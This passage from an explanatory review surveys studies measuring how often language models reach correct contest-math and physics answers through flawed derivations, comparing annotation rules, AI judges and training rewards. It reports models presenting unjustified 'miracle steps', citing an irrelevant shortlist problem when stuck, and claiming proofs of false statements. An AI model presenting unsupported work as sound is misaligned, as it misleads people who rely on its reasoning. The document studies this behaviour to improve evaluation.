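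Guo and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the annotators. QwQ-32B, one of the two models that wrote the solutions, had an F1 score of 52.9 for detecting flawed solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3. The much cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 83.4 when it checked each step separately with a list of error types. For comparison, a judge that rejected every solution would score about 75 on the 146 final-answer problems, because 88 of the solutions were flawed, counting those with wrong answers.

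### 680 solutions by a small model

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) examines 680 solutions by a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The study collected four solutions to each of 170 problems, whereas MathOlympiadEval has only one per problem. The study's problems are all 30 from AIME 2024, 40 from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC, the exams that lead to the AIME), and 50 each from MATH and OlympiadBench.

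Gemini 2.5 Pro first proposed a list of ways flawed solutions reached correct answers. Four annotators, all PhD students with substantial training in advanced mathematics, then judged the solutions and assigned each flawed one to a type on the list or to "Other". They could use web search and language models, and discarded solutions beyond their expertise.

People judged 152 of 403 solutions flawed, which works out to 37.7%, according to a table that compares human verdicts with Gemini's. The solutions came from the version of the model trained with final-answer reinforcement learning. The 403 are probably the answer-correct solutions among the 680, minus any that the annotators discarded, which would put final-answer accuracy at about 59%. Treating the solutions as independent gives a 95% interval of 33% to 43% for the flawed share, but the real uncertainty is larger because up to four solutions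 answer the same problem.

Yuan and colleagues also break down the human verdicts by benchmark. These figures cover a second version of the model that the team trained with a different reward.

| Benchmark | Answer-correct solutions | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 44 | 13.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 40.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 | 45.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 52.5% |

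The share of flawed solutions is far lower on MATH than on the other three. AMC problems are generally easier than AIME problems, yet a slightly higher share of their solutions is flawed. With only 71 AIME solutions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Six types of flaw

The final list has six types of flaw:

- **Inductive overgeneralization.** The model tests a few cases and declares that a pattern always holds, or that no further solutions exist.
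- **Outcome irrelevance.** The error does not affect the requested quantity, or two errors cancel. In one solution, the model correctly shows that a transformation returns every point to its starting place after two applications. It then miscalculates a point as (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) while checking its finished answer.
- **Neglected operational preconditions.** The model uses an operation without checking that it is allowed, for example by rewriting log(x²) as 2 log x without establishing that x is positive.
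- **Unverified assumptions.** The model assumes a convenient structure, for example that an unknown function is linear. The quadratic guess in MathOlympiadEval would belong here.
- **Numerical coincidence.** An invalid method gives a number that happens to match. A problem asks for m + n, where m/n is a probability. The model finds 9/20 and the correct probability is 7/22, but both sums are 29.
- **Miracle steps.** The model jumps to the correct answer from work that doesn't lead there. In one case it solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and gives x = 73 in the next step.

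Guo and colleagues label one MathOlympiadEval solution a calculation error, but it also looks like a miracle step. The task is to find the value of an expression involving a triangle's sides. The model misplaces one corner early on and arrives at 5(x − 3) ÷ (x − 5), where x is the length of a side. It then writes that this "simplifies to 3", the correct answer, but the fraction equals 3 only when x is 0, which is impossible because x is longer than 5.

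Experiments by Yuan and colleagues suggest that miracle steps are linked to answers the model can recall without the derivation, including some it memorized in pretraining. The evidence is a correlation, and they acknowledge that easy problems or guessable answers could also explain the link.

Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count flaw types on a larger scale. In solutions by the model trained on final answers, it labeled 232 cases of neglected preconditions, 213 of unverified assumptions, 175 of miracle steps and 67 of outcome irrelevance. These are counts of labels, and one solution can have several. The counts also mix serious failures with small omissions, since a jump from −827 to 73 and a missing remark that x is positive each count once.

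### Leading models on 32 selected questions

Yuan and colleagues then tested four leading models of 2025 on a "challenge set" of 32 questions. Each model answered every question once, and people read the solutions.

| Model | Correct answers | Flawed | Flawed share | 95% interval | Sound solutions, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 13.8% | 6–31% | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 29.6% | 16–48% | 19 |
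| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 42.3% | 26–61% | 15 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48.0% | 30–67% | 13 |

Yuan and colleagues picked these questions because every correct answer that the small model gave to them was flawed. The set therefore favors problems on which a shortcut leads to the right answer, and the shares probably overstate how common flawed derivations are in the four models' work on ordinary benchmark questions. The results do show that larger models can take the same shortcuts.

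The models differ much more in their derivations than in their answers. GPT-5 answered four more questions correctly than o4-mini but gave 12 more sound solutions. The annotators sometimes found o4-mini's solutions hard to assess because they were so concise or truncated, and Yuan and colleagues think this may have raised its flawed share.

Some of the rejected solutions came close to a proof. One problem is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023 in a triangle of numbers. Each row after the first begins and ends with 1, and each interior entry is 1 more than the sum of the two numbers diagonally above it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet calculated values row by row, noticed that row 21 matched row 1, and claimed without proof that the values repeat every 20 rows.

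The claim is correct, and one more observation proves it. The sum of row n is twice the previous sum plus n − 2, so its last digit depends only on the last digits of the previous sum and of n. The sums of rows 1 and 21 end in the same digit, and so do the row numbers, so the last digits after row 21 must repeat those after row 1. The annotators were entitled to reject a solution without this observation, but the omission is much smaller than the one in the IMO solution about divisors.

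Another problem is to find how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. GPT-5 ignored a possible zero denominator while simplifying, and o4-mini made a substitution error. Claude 4 Sonnet found the pair a = 1/2, b = 1 by trial, tried some others that didn't work, and gave it as the only solution.

All three gave the correct answer, one pair. One proof uses the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, with equality only when the numbers are equal. The three factors are therefore at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), and multiplying these bounds gives exactly 32ab. Equality requires 1 = 2a, 2 = 2b and 2a = b, so the only solution is a = 1/2 and b = 1, the pair that Claude 4 Sonnet found.

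### Standard and verified pass@N on AIME 2024

Yuan and colleagues also measured how much pass@N overstates the number of problems a model can solve soundly. Their verified pass@N counts a problem as solved only if at least one of N solutions has the correct answer and a derivation that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts. On AIME 2024 with N = 1024, the model trained on final answers had a verified pass@N of 26.7%, equivalent to 8 of the 30 problems. Its standard pass@N was substantially higher, and the gap widened as N grew.

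The miracle-steps study compared this model with one trained on a "rubric reward". Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point marking scheme for each training problem, and a small reward model learned to score solutions against it. This score replaced the reward for a matching answer. The rubric-trained model's verified pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was 62.6%, and its gap between standard and verified scores was smaller. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50.

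The human verdicts on single solutions show a smaller improvement. The model trained on final answers produced 403 solutions with correct answers, of which 152 were flawed. The model trained on rubrics produced 457, of which 153 were flawed. The flawed share fell from 37.7% to 33.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Rubric training seems to have produced 53 more sound solutions without reducing the number of flawed ones.

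A change in the types of flaw may explain part of this. Miracle steps became rarer, but cases of outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118. Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise to longer solutions, which offer more opportunities for harmless slips. A yes-or-no verdict on whether a solution is flawed doesn't distinguish a slip in an unnecessary check from an answer reached without justification, so it can miss a real improvement.

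Gemini's reliability as a judge also affects the verified scores. In Yuan and colleagues' own table, people considered 93 of the 388 solutions that Gemini rejected (24%) to be sound, which contradicts their statement that it makes "very few spurious accusations". The 98.1% precision they report is the share of solutions Gemini accepted that were sound, so it doesn't measure how often Gemini wrongly rejected a solution.

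Gemini accepted only 9 of 304 flawed solutions (3%), but a small error rate can matter when a model makes 1,024 attempts. If a model wrote 100 flawed solutions with the correct answer to a problem and no sound ones, and Gemini's mistakes were independent, the chance of it accepting at least one would be about 95%. Its mistakes are probably not independent, because similar solutions tend to get similar verdicts, but verified pass@1024 could still be too high. Wrongly rejecting sound solutions has less effect when there are many attempts, since one accepted solution is enough for the problem to count as solved.

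A smaller manual check found a less severe problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on final-answer rewards. For AIME 2024 problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts, the researchers read every solution that reached the correct answer. The trained model had six such problems, and four of them had at least one sound solution. The base model had seven. One was ambiguous because the solution skipped steps, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution.

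On this evidence, pass@N is correct about most of the hardest problems it counts as solved, though six problems are too few for a reliable estimate. The result was similar on the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve, where the trained model had a sound solution to 23 of 25 and the base model to 24 of 25.

### Do final-answer rewards favor sound derivations?

The same paper found that base models catch up with their trained versions on standard pass@N as N grows, and eventually overtake them. It argues that this happens because training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but doesn't teach it new ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* disputes this, arguing that base models catch up partly through lucky answers.

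That paper compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on final-answer rewards, using its CoT-Pass@K measure, which requires a sound derivation. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1024. However, an 8-billion-parameter model judged the derivations, and the researchers manually checked only some of its verdicts on the hardest problems. The human readings above are evidence against this advantage, since they found sound derivations for nearly all of the hardest problems the base model solved.

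The paper also gives a mathematical argument for why rewarding correct answers should encourage sound derivations. The argument applies to GRPO, a common training method in which a model writes a group of solutions to a problem. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards.

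Let p be the fraction of solutions with a sound derivation, α the chance that a sound derivation ends in the correct answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. For a large group, the expected advantages are

sound derivation: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

flawed derivation: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

If α is greater than β, sound derivations have a positive advantage on average and flawed ones have a negative advantage. For example, if p = 0.4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the average reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. The average advantage is then 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36 for sound derivations and 0.3 − 0.54 = −0.24 for flawed ones.

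The argument is correct under its assumptions, but it describes averages over all solutions, including those with wrong answers. When a flawed derivation reaches the correct answer, training still reinforces it as strongly as a sound one. The average for flawed derivations is negative only because the rest end in wrong answers. In the example, a third of the rewarded solutions are flawed.

The effect also depends on how hard it is to reach the correct answer by luck. If flawed derivations succeed 85% of the time and sound ones 95%, the expected advantage of a sound derivation is about a quarter of that in the example. The paper acknowledges that training may reinforce a model's biases when they happen to produce correct answers. On problems like those in CHAMP, where guesses often succeed, final-answer rewards would do little to favor sound derivations.

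The researchers also tracked derivations during their own training run, again starting from Qwen2.5-32B. According to the 8-billion-parameter judge, the share of correct answers with sound derivations rose steadily but slowly from the first steps of training. After 180 steps, final-answer accuracy was close to 100% on most of the easier training questions (those the base model had answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts). A substantial fraction of the solutions to these easier questions still had flawed derivations, but nearly all the solutions earned the full reward, so the reward provided little signal for favoring sound derivations over flawed ones.

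## Frontier models asked for proofs and full derivations (2025 and 2026)

When a short solution leaves out an argument, a reader can't tell whether the model lacked the argument or just didn't write it down. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) reduced this ambiguity by telling models to write complete proofs for human graders, even on contest problems that ask only for a number. The corpus has 5,062 solutions by six models to 1,010 problems, of which 112 come from four 2025 final-answer contests: the AIME (24), the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament or HMMT (26), and contests at Brown (28) and Stanford (34).

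The prompt included a warning that graders would treat any unexplained step as one the model could not explain. Its instructions were to show all computations, cite only well-known theorems (such as those with a Wikipedia page), and admit when something could not be proved.

For the 112 final-answer problems, the researchers kept only solutions with the correct answer and had the model retry when it was wrong. This left 438 solutions. The retries probably raise the share of flawed solutions a little, because a correct answer that takes several attempts is more likely to have been reached by luck.

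The 13 judges had competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. They accepted any proof that would earn at least 5 of 7 points, so a proof could pass with a small, easily fixed calculation error or an easy missing case. They rejected proofs that omitted heavy algebra, called a non-obvious step trivial, generalized from a pattern without proof, or cited a theorem that the judges could not quickly find online. For most of the project, the judges also saw a list of possible problems with each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which they said helped them find errors.

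### Two models with similar answers and different proofs

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy on these contests, but their proofs differed considerably in quality. Dekoninck and colleagues report that requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, and that "only 59.5%" of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

The share of o3's correct answers that had flawed proofs depends on what the 59.5% figure measures. If it is o3's full-solution accuracy, its final-answer accuracy was just under 90%, and about a third of its correct answers had flawed proofs. If it is the share of o3's correct answers with valid proofs, the flawed share was 40.5%, and a drop of almost 30 points would imply a final-answer accuracy of only about 73%. The first reading is more likely, because the paper says it compares final-answer accuracy with the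 overall rate of correct proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flawed share is 8% or 9% under either reading.

Some of Gemini's 8% may be grading error. The researchers estimate that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time, so even if all of a model's proofs were sound, about 5% would be marked as flawed. Grading error can't explain o3's result. On each of the four contests, at least 92.6% of the best model's proofs passed, and on the Brown contest they all did. In this part of the corpus, harder problems had more invalid proofs, and geometry had the highest rate of invalid proofs among the four main subjects.

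Part of o3's deficit could reflect honesty. The researchers analyzed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions from the corpus. The model said that it could not solve the problem in only 114 of them, and o3 wrote 109 of those. A solution that gives the correct answer and says the proof is missing counts as flawed, but it misleads the reader less than a false proof does. The paper doesn't report how many of o3's rejected solutions to the final-answer problems were of this kind.

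The corpus also includes 114 problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. When a problem had a final answer, the researchers supplied it in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid proofs for almost 83% of the Putnam problems. The failures show that knowing the answer is not always enough for a model to derive it, at least on problems at this level.

### Reversed inequalities and a misused citation

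The examples of errors in the paper come from the whole corpus, which consists mostly of proof problems, so they don't show how often each error occurs behind correct final answers. One of them does show how a model can reach a true conclusion through an invalid step. DeepSeek-R1 had to work with positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1, and its aim was the inequality

(a + b)/(a + b + 1) + (b + c)/(b + c + 1) + (c + a)/(c + a + 1) ≥ 2

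The model correctly shows that the left side is at least 3 − S/3, where S is the sum of the cube roots of a, b and c, and that S is at least 3. This makes 3 − S/3 at most 2, but the model writes that it is at least 2. The two facts therefore don't show whether the left side can fall below 2.

The inequality is still true and has a short proof. Let a = x³, b = y³ and c = z³, so that xyz = 1. Since x³ + y³ is at least xy(x + y), the denominator a + b + 1 is at least xy(x + y + z), so 1/(a + b + 1) is at most z/(x + y + z). Adding the three bounds of this form shows that the three reciprocals sum to at most 1. The left side of the inequality is 3 minus that sum, so it is at least 2.

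In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited problem G8 from the 2004 IMO shortlist, a list of candidate problems for the olympiad. G8 is a real geometry problem, but the model often cited it on problems unrelated to geometry, always at a point where it seemed to be stuck. No other model did this. These steps are invented because G8 does not contain the argument the model attributes to it.

One such citation appears in Gemini's solution to a problem about n contestants in a queue. If contestant number i has at least i others in front of her, the jury can make her pay one euro and move forward i places. The task is to find the most the jury can collect. Gemini derives an equation, rejects it as useless because it holds for any sequence of moves, and writes that it will use the argument from the "ISL 2004 G8 solution notes".

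A counting argument bounds the total number of moves without geometry. When contestant i moves, she passes i people, and at least one of them has a higher number because only i − 1 people have lower ones. She can pass the same higher-numbered contestant again only after that contestant has moved past her. Let xᵢ be the number of moves contestant i makes. Then xᵢ is at most the sum of (xⱼ + 1) over all j greater than i. Contestant n can never move, so the bounds, starting from contestant n and counting down, are 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on. They add up to 2ⁿ − n − 1. A full solution would still have to show that the jury can reach this total.

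### Proof grades in 2026

MathArena, a website that tests models on mathematics, supplied the final-answer problems in the corpus. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, describes MathArena's more recent results and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. The grading covered only the final answers, not the derivations. A program compared the answers with the key, a language model checked the comparison, and people reviewed the few cases in which the program and the language model disagreed.

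People examined proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems worth seven points each. The percentages in the table match whole numbers of points out of 168, which would be the maximum score for four attempts at each problem. The final-answer column appears to show the average score across AIME, HMMT and two sets of harder contest problems.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | USAMO 2026 proof grade | Implied points out of 168 |
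|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 165 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 160 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 125 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 102 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 79 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | 75 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points behind it on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost perfectly on AIME 2026 but earned less than half the points on the USAMO. A year earlier, the best model had scored just under 5% on USAMO 2025, so proof writing improved quickly.

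Dekoninck and colleagues had a language model draft a marking scheme for each problem, then substantially rewrote most of them. Three models graded every proof, and the lowest of their final grades counted. The researchers then reviewed every solution by hand alongside the models' explanations. On the two geometry problems, where some proofs included pages of algebra, they assumed that the three models had together found every relevant error and mainly checked that the grades were consistent.

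The human review changed little, leaving GPT-5.4's grade at 95.2% and raising those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6 points each. Single judges were less reliable. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone would have given Claude Opus 4.6 a grade of 66.1%. The comparison of human and automatic grades by model omits GPT-5.5, which had the highest score.

The USAMO grades are good evidence that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can write sound proofs of hard problems when a prompt asks for them. They can probably also derive most AIME answers, since AIME problems are generally easier. However, the grades don't show how often the models derive those answers in practice. A model asked only for an integer can test small cases and extrapolate, even if it could have written a proof.

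A weaker model's low USAMO grade also doesn't show that its correct AIME answers rest on flawed derivations. Claude Opus 4.6 may have derived all its AIME answers soundly and lost points on the USAMO because those problems are harder. USAMO grades also include partial credit and cover attempts that failed entirely, so the gap between a model's AIME score and its USAMO grade is not a useful measure of flawed derivations.

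No study in this section had people read late-2026 models' AIME or HMMT solutions step by step. Only the Open Proof Corpus had people read solutions to those contests that reached the correct answer, and its models date from the first half of 2025. MathArena has since retired both contests from its active tests because the leading models solve nearly every problem.

### Asking for proofs of false statements

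In BrokenArXiv, one of the newer MathArena tests, a model must try to prove a statement that recent research has shown to be false. One such statement is that in some non-commutative group with an odd number of elements, two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. Any supposed proof must contain an error, so the judge, also a language model, only has to determine whether the tested model claims to have proved the statement. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 95 of 100 responses.

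When the test first appeared in March 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues found that models regularly claimed to have proved the false statements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never did so in 168 responses to the August version. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said it could not prove the statement in the other 91.

Other recent models are less reliable. A response earns 0 points out of 3 for claiming to prove the false statement, 1 for proving a version it altered without saying so, 2 for admitting failure and 3 for rejecting the statement. If the altered version is still plainly false, the response earns at most 1 point, even if the model admits the change. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% on the October version, so at least 40% of its responses must have earned 0 or 1.

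These statements come from research papers, and a model might behave differently on contest problems. On a set of research-level questions from August, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong final answers and presented all of them as guesses. The paper doesn't report how many correct answers the model also presented as guesses, which one would need to know to estimate how often its correct answers rest on flawed derivations.

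### False steps in physics derivations

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps, with one logical operation per step. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the correct answer, and 24 of those (15.6%) contained a false step. The 95% interval for that share is about 11% to 22% if the solutions are treated as independent.

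Under the annotation rule, a step counts as an error only if it makes a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the model's own earlier reasoning. A false claim counts even if it is irrelevant or the model corrects it later. An omitted derivation or an unsupported but plausible claim does not count. The Open Proof Corpus used almost the opposite rule, which let judges excuse a small mistake but not a missing argument.

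Most of the false steps did no damage to the argument:

| Role of the false step | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an exploratory attempt, or corrected before the conclusion | 8 |
| In a supplementary claim | 7 |
| A numerical or algebraic error too small to change the conclusion | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

Only two of the 154 correct answers (1.3%) therefore rested on an argument undermined by a false step. This figure would probably be higher if unjustified steps also counted.

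In one of the two solutions, the model had to determine whether a resonance frequency of a modeled violin goes up or down when the player puts a mute on the bridge. It answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. That answer is correct, but the actual reason is that the mute adds mass. With only two possible answers, a wrong argument has a good chance of giving the correct one.

The other question asks how many values in a spectrum from a theory with extra dimensions lie below 14. The model used a wrong frequency and claimed that every nonzero value occurs exactly twice. The relevant values are actually distinct, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count is the same. Similarly, in the MATH problem about an integer part, a wrong decimal value led to the correct answer.

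Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated where the errors were in all 237. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and set the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that annotators who know the reference answer may overlook subtle errors in solutions that reach it.

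The researchers also found that 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely had an official answer that was wrong or physically defective. In the final set, 14 of the 79 questions have corrected answers. Under the original key, a sound derivation could have been marked wrong, and a model that reproduced the official mistake would have received full credit.

### Shortcuts without a false step

In the shortcut study described earlier, Ren and colleagues examined whether a solution avoids the reasoning that its problem was meant to test. Experts with PhDs labeled solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard problems. They found shortcuts in 45.9% of the solutions in mathematics, 26.5% in physics and 33.0% in chemistry.

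These percentages don't measure how often shortcuts normally occur, because the researchers deliberately took 107 solutions that an automatic auditor had flagged and 193 that it had not, to make sure that the experts saw enough shortcuts. The sample also doesn't appear to be limited to correct answers. The human labels show that experts recognize many shortcuts in the work of leading models, but not what share of correct answers rest on one.

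A shortcut can also be a valid solution. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to it. The model takes the sixth root, about 200,162, tests the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues classify this as a shortcut and object that it only checks a candidate against the given product. But every whole number has only one prime factorization, so finding six primes with the right product proves the answer, even if the search bypasses the intended method.

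The paper's estimates of how many correct answers rest on shortcuts come from an AI detector and range from 8.2% to 44.1% across models. The researchers call these rates lower bounds because the detector found only 61% of the shortcuts the experts had identified, but their figures imply that it also flagged about 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. If both error rates held elsewhere, the detector would overestimate the share of solutions with shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30%. The false-positive rate must be lower on easy problems, since the detector flagged only 2.2% of solutions there.

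The study also instructed a model to give a valid derivation or abstain. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strictest instruction lowered final-answer accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the model declined to answer 27.3% of the time. The share of problems with a correct answer and no detected shortcut fell much less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. About 19% of correct answers had a detected shortcut without the instruction, compared with about 6% with it. The instruction removed most of the suspect answers, but also some that the model had apparently derived properly.

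### A process score out of 10

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, used an AI judge to score whole derivations. Their benchmark has 150 problems on topics such as logical constraints, number theory and spatial reasoning. People wrote a "reasoning skeleton" for each problem, listing two to ten intermediate claims that lead to the answer. Fourteen models, including ones from the GPT-5, Gemini, Claude and Qwen families, wrote one solution to each problem, for a total of 2,100. Of these, 996 had the correct answer, and 66 (6.6% of those) scored 3 or less out of 10 for process. The paper calls these 66 lucky guesses.

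The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, marks each step as valid or invalid with the skeleton as a guide. A formula then turns the marks into a score:

process score = 10 × (valid steps ÷ all steps) − length penalty − first-error penalty

The length penalty grows as the number of steps moves further from the skeleton's, up to 3 points. The first-error penalty is 5 points if the first step is wrong and shrinks as the first error comes later. If the result is negative, the score is 0.

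When a five-step solution to a problem with a five-step skeleton has one invalid step, it scores 8 points before penalties. If the invalid step is the first, the penalty lowers the score to exactly 3, and the solution counts as a lucky guess. If it comes later, the score stays above 3. The lucky-guess category therefore includes badly flawed solutions and some with a single early error, but leaves out many with one later error, so 6.6% probably underestimates the flawed share.

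The formula also penalizes solutions for reasons unrelated to soundness. An eight-step solution to the same problem loses the full 3 points for length and scores 7 even if every step is valid. Length alone can't lower a score to 3, but it can push a solution with one later mistake below the threshold.

People did not check the 66 solutions as a group. Three annotators with degrees in mathematics or related fields scored solutions on a different 10-point scale, with up to 7 points for covering the skeleton's steps and 3 for the correct answer. Their scores correlated moderately with the judge's (0.64). The same judge's scores matched human scores better when it was given only the final answer instead of the skeleton. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues suspect that this version was more likely to accept valid routes that differed from the skeleton. If so, some of the 66 may be sound solutions that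 differ from the skeleton.

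## How annotators disagreed and how their rules differed

The measured share of correct answers with flawed derivations depends partly on what annotators were told to mark and how consistently they marked it. The rules differ most in how they treat missing arguments. In an invented example, the problem is to find every prime p for which p² + 2 is also prime. The solution notes that p = 3 gives 11, which is prime, states without proof that p² + 2 is composite for every other prime, and concludes that the answer is 3.

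Every statement in this solution is true, but it omits the lemma the proof depends on. If p is a prime other than 3, it is one more or one less than a multiple of 3, so p² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. Therefore p² + 2 is a multiple of 3 greater than 3, so it is composite.

Suppose a second version of the solution includes this lemma and its proof but also states that 5² + 2 = 24. The correct value is 27, but nothing else in the solution depends on this error. The table shows how annotators following each study's written rule would probably judge the two versions.

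| Study | What counts as a flaw | Lemma left out | Harmless slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues (DeepMind) | A "major mistake": false information, or a step that someone must undo to reach the solution | Accept | Reject |
| Mao and colleagues (CHAMP) | Objective mistakes only | Probably accept | Reject |
| Zheng and colleagues (ProcessBench) | Mathematical, logical and conceptual errors, and missing justifications that affect validity | Reject | Reject |
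| Wang and colleagues | Jumps in reasoning and logical, calculation or conceptual errors, except minor ones that don't affect the answer | Reject | Accept |
| Guo and colleagues (MathOlympiadEval) | Any step that does not follow from the problem and earlier steps | Reject | Reject |
| Yeadon and colleagues | False claims only | Accept | Reject |

The rules can't be ranked from lenient to strict, because Wang's and Yeadon's groups would reach opposite verdicts on both versions. Whether a model tends to skip arguments or make harmless slips determines which rule gives the higher share of flawed derivations.

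It is uncertain whether CHAMP's annotators would reject the invented solution for its missing lemma. Mao and colleagues rejected a solution in which GPT-4 tested five pairs of exponents and took the smallest difference as the minimum. Drawing a general conclusion from a few cases is an objective mistake in logic. The invented solution gives no reason for its general claim, so it contains no faulty inference to mark. Under a rule that counts only mistakes, a model that gives a bad reason can therefore score worse than one that gives none.

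Wang's rule also leaves room for judgment. An annotator might excuse the missing lemma as minor because it doesn't affect the final answer. Rejection is more likely, though, because the lemma is essentially the whole proof and the rule lists omitting essential steps as a flaw.

Even a rule that every step must follow leaves open how much a solution must explain. Strictly speaking, the claim that p² + 2 is composite does follow from the problem, since it is a provable fact about primes. The rule has to mean that a reader can see why a step follows, and a number theorist would see this sooner than most students, so two annotators could apply the rule conscientiously and still disagree.

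### What DeepMind's two raters agreed on

Uesato and colleagues had two people rate each solution, so their results show how much the flawed share depends on the rater. The table gives the percentage of solutions with correct answers that both raters flagged and the percentage that at least one flagged. The published flawed share is the average of these two percentages.

| System | Both raters | At least one | Both as a share of flagged |
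|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + final-answer reinforcement learning, majority voting | 7.9% | 31.7% | 25% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, majority voting | 4.8% | 18.0% | 27% |
| Few-shot + final-answer reinforcement learning, outcome reranking | 2.1% | 22.8% | 9% |
| Few-shot + reinforcement learning on outcome reward model, outcome reranking | 2.6% | 8.4% | 31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, process reranking | 0.5% | 6.5% | 8% |
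| Supervised fine-tuning + reinforcement learning on outcome reward model, outcome reranking | 0.0% | 6.8% | 0% |

For the system with the highest share, 19.8%, both raters flagged only a quarter of the solutions that either flagged. That is still about twice the overlap expected by chance, because two raters who each flagged 19.8% of solutions at random would both flag about 3.9%.

For the system with the lowest share, 3.4%, the raters did not agree on any flawed solution. If they had flagged solutions at random at that rate, they would have agreed on about 0.2 out of 200, so the ratings are no evidence that they were detecting the same flaws. The system may have had almost no real flaws, or each rater may have missed the ones the other found.

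The raters' disagreements do not change the direction of the main comparison between training methods. Final-answer reinforcement learning on the few-shot model has a higher share of flagged solutions than supervised fine-tuning, whether the count includes only solutions flagged by both raters (7.9% against 4.8%) or all those flagged by at least one (31.7% against 18.0%).

Training the reranked few-shot system with the reward model's scores, instead of checking answers against the key, lowered the average share of its solutions flagged as flawed from 12.4% to 5.5%. However, the share flagged by both raters was 2.1% with the answer key and 2.6% with the reward model, so the whole improvement came from solutions that only one rater flagged. Those solutions may well have contained real flaws, but the evidence for the improvement is weaker than the averages suggest.

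For the first system in the table, both raters flagged 7.9% of solutions and at least one flagged 31.7%, but the true flawed share could be outside that range. Suppose that half of the solutions were flawed, every flag was correct, and each rater independently found 40% of the flaws. Each rater would then flag 20% of the solutions, both would flag 8%, and at least one would flag 32%, which nearly matches the table even though the true share is 50%. The true share could also be below 7.9% if both raters sometimes flagged the same sound solution. The first scenario is unlikely to hold in full, because at least one flag in the paper's five printed examples was a false alarm over a blank line.

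Across the evaluation, the raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a solution was sound. That sounds high, but most of the solutions were sound, so two raters who accepted nearly everything would agree on most of them too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Uesato and colleagues report a kappa of 0.34, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

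On the training data, the raters agreed 92% of the time on the first wrong step, with a kappa of 0.915. The solutions in that data came from problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. Uesato and colleagues think that solutions with wrong answers often contain a clear mistake, while flaws in solutions with correct answers can be more subtle.

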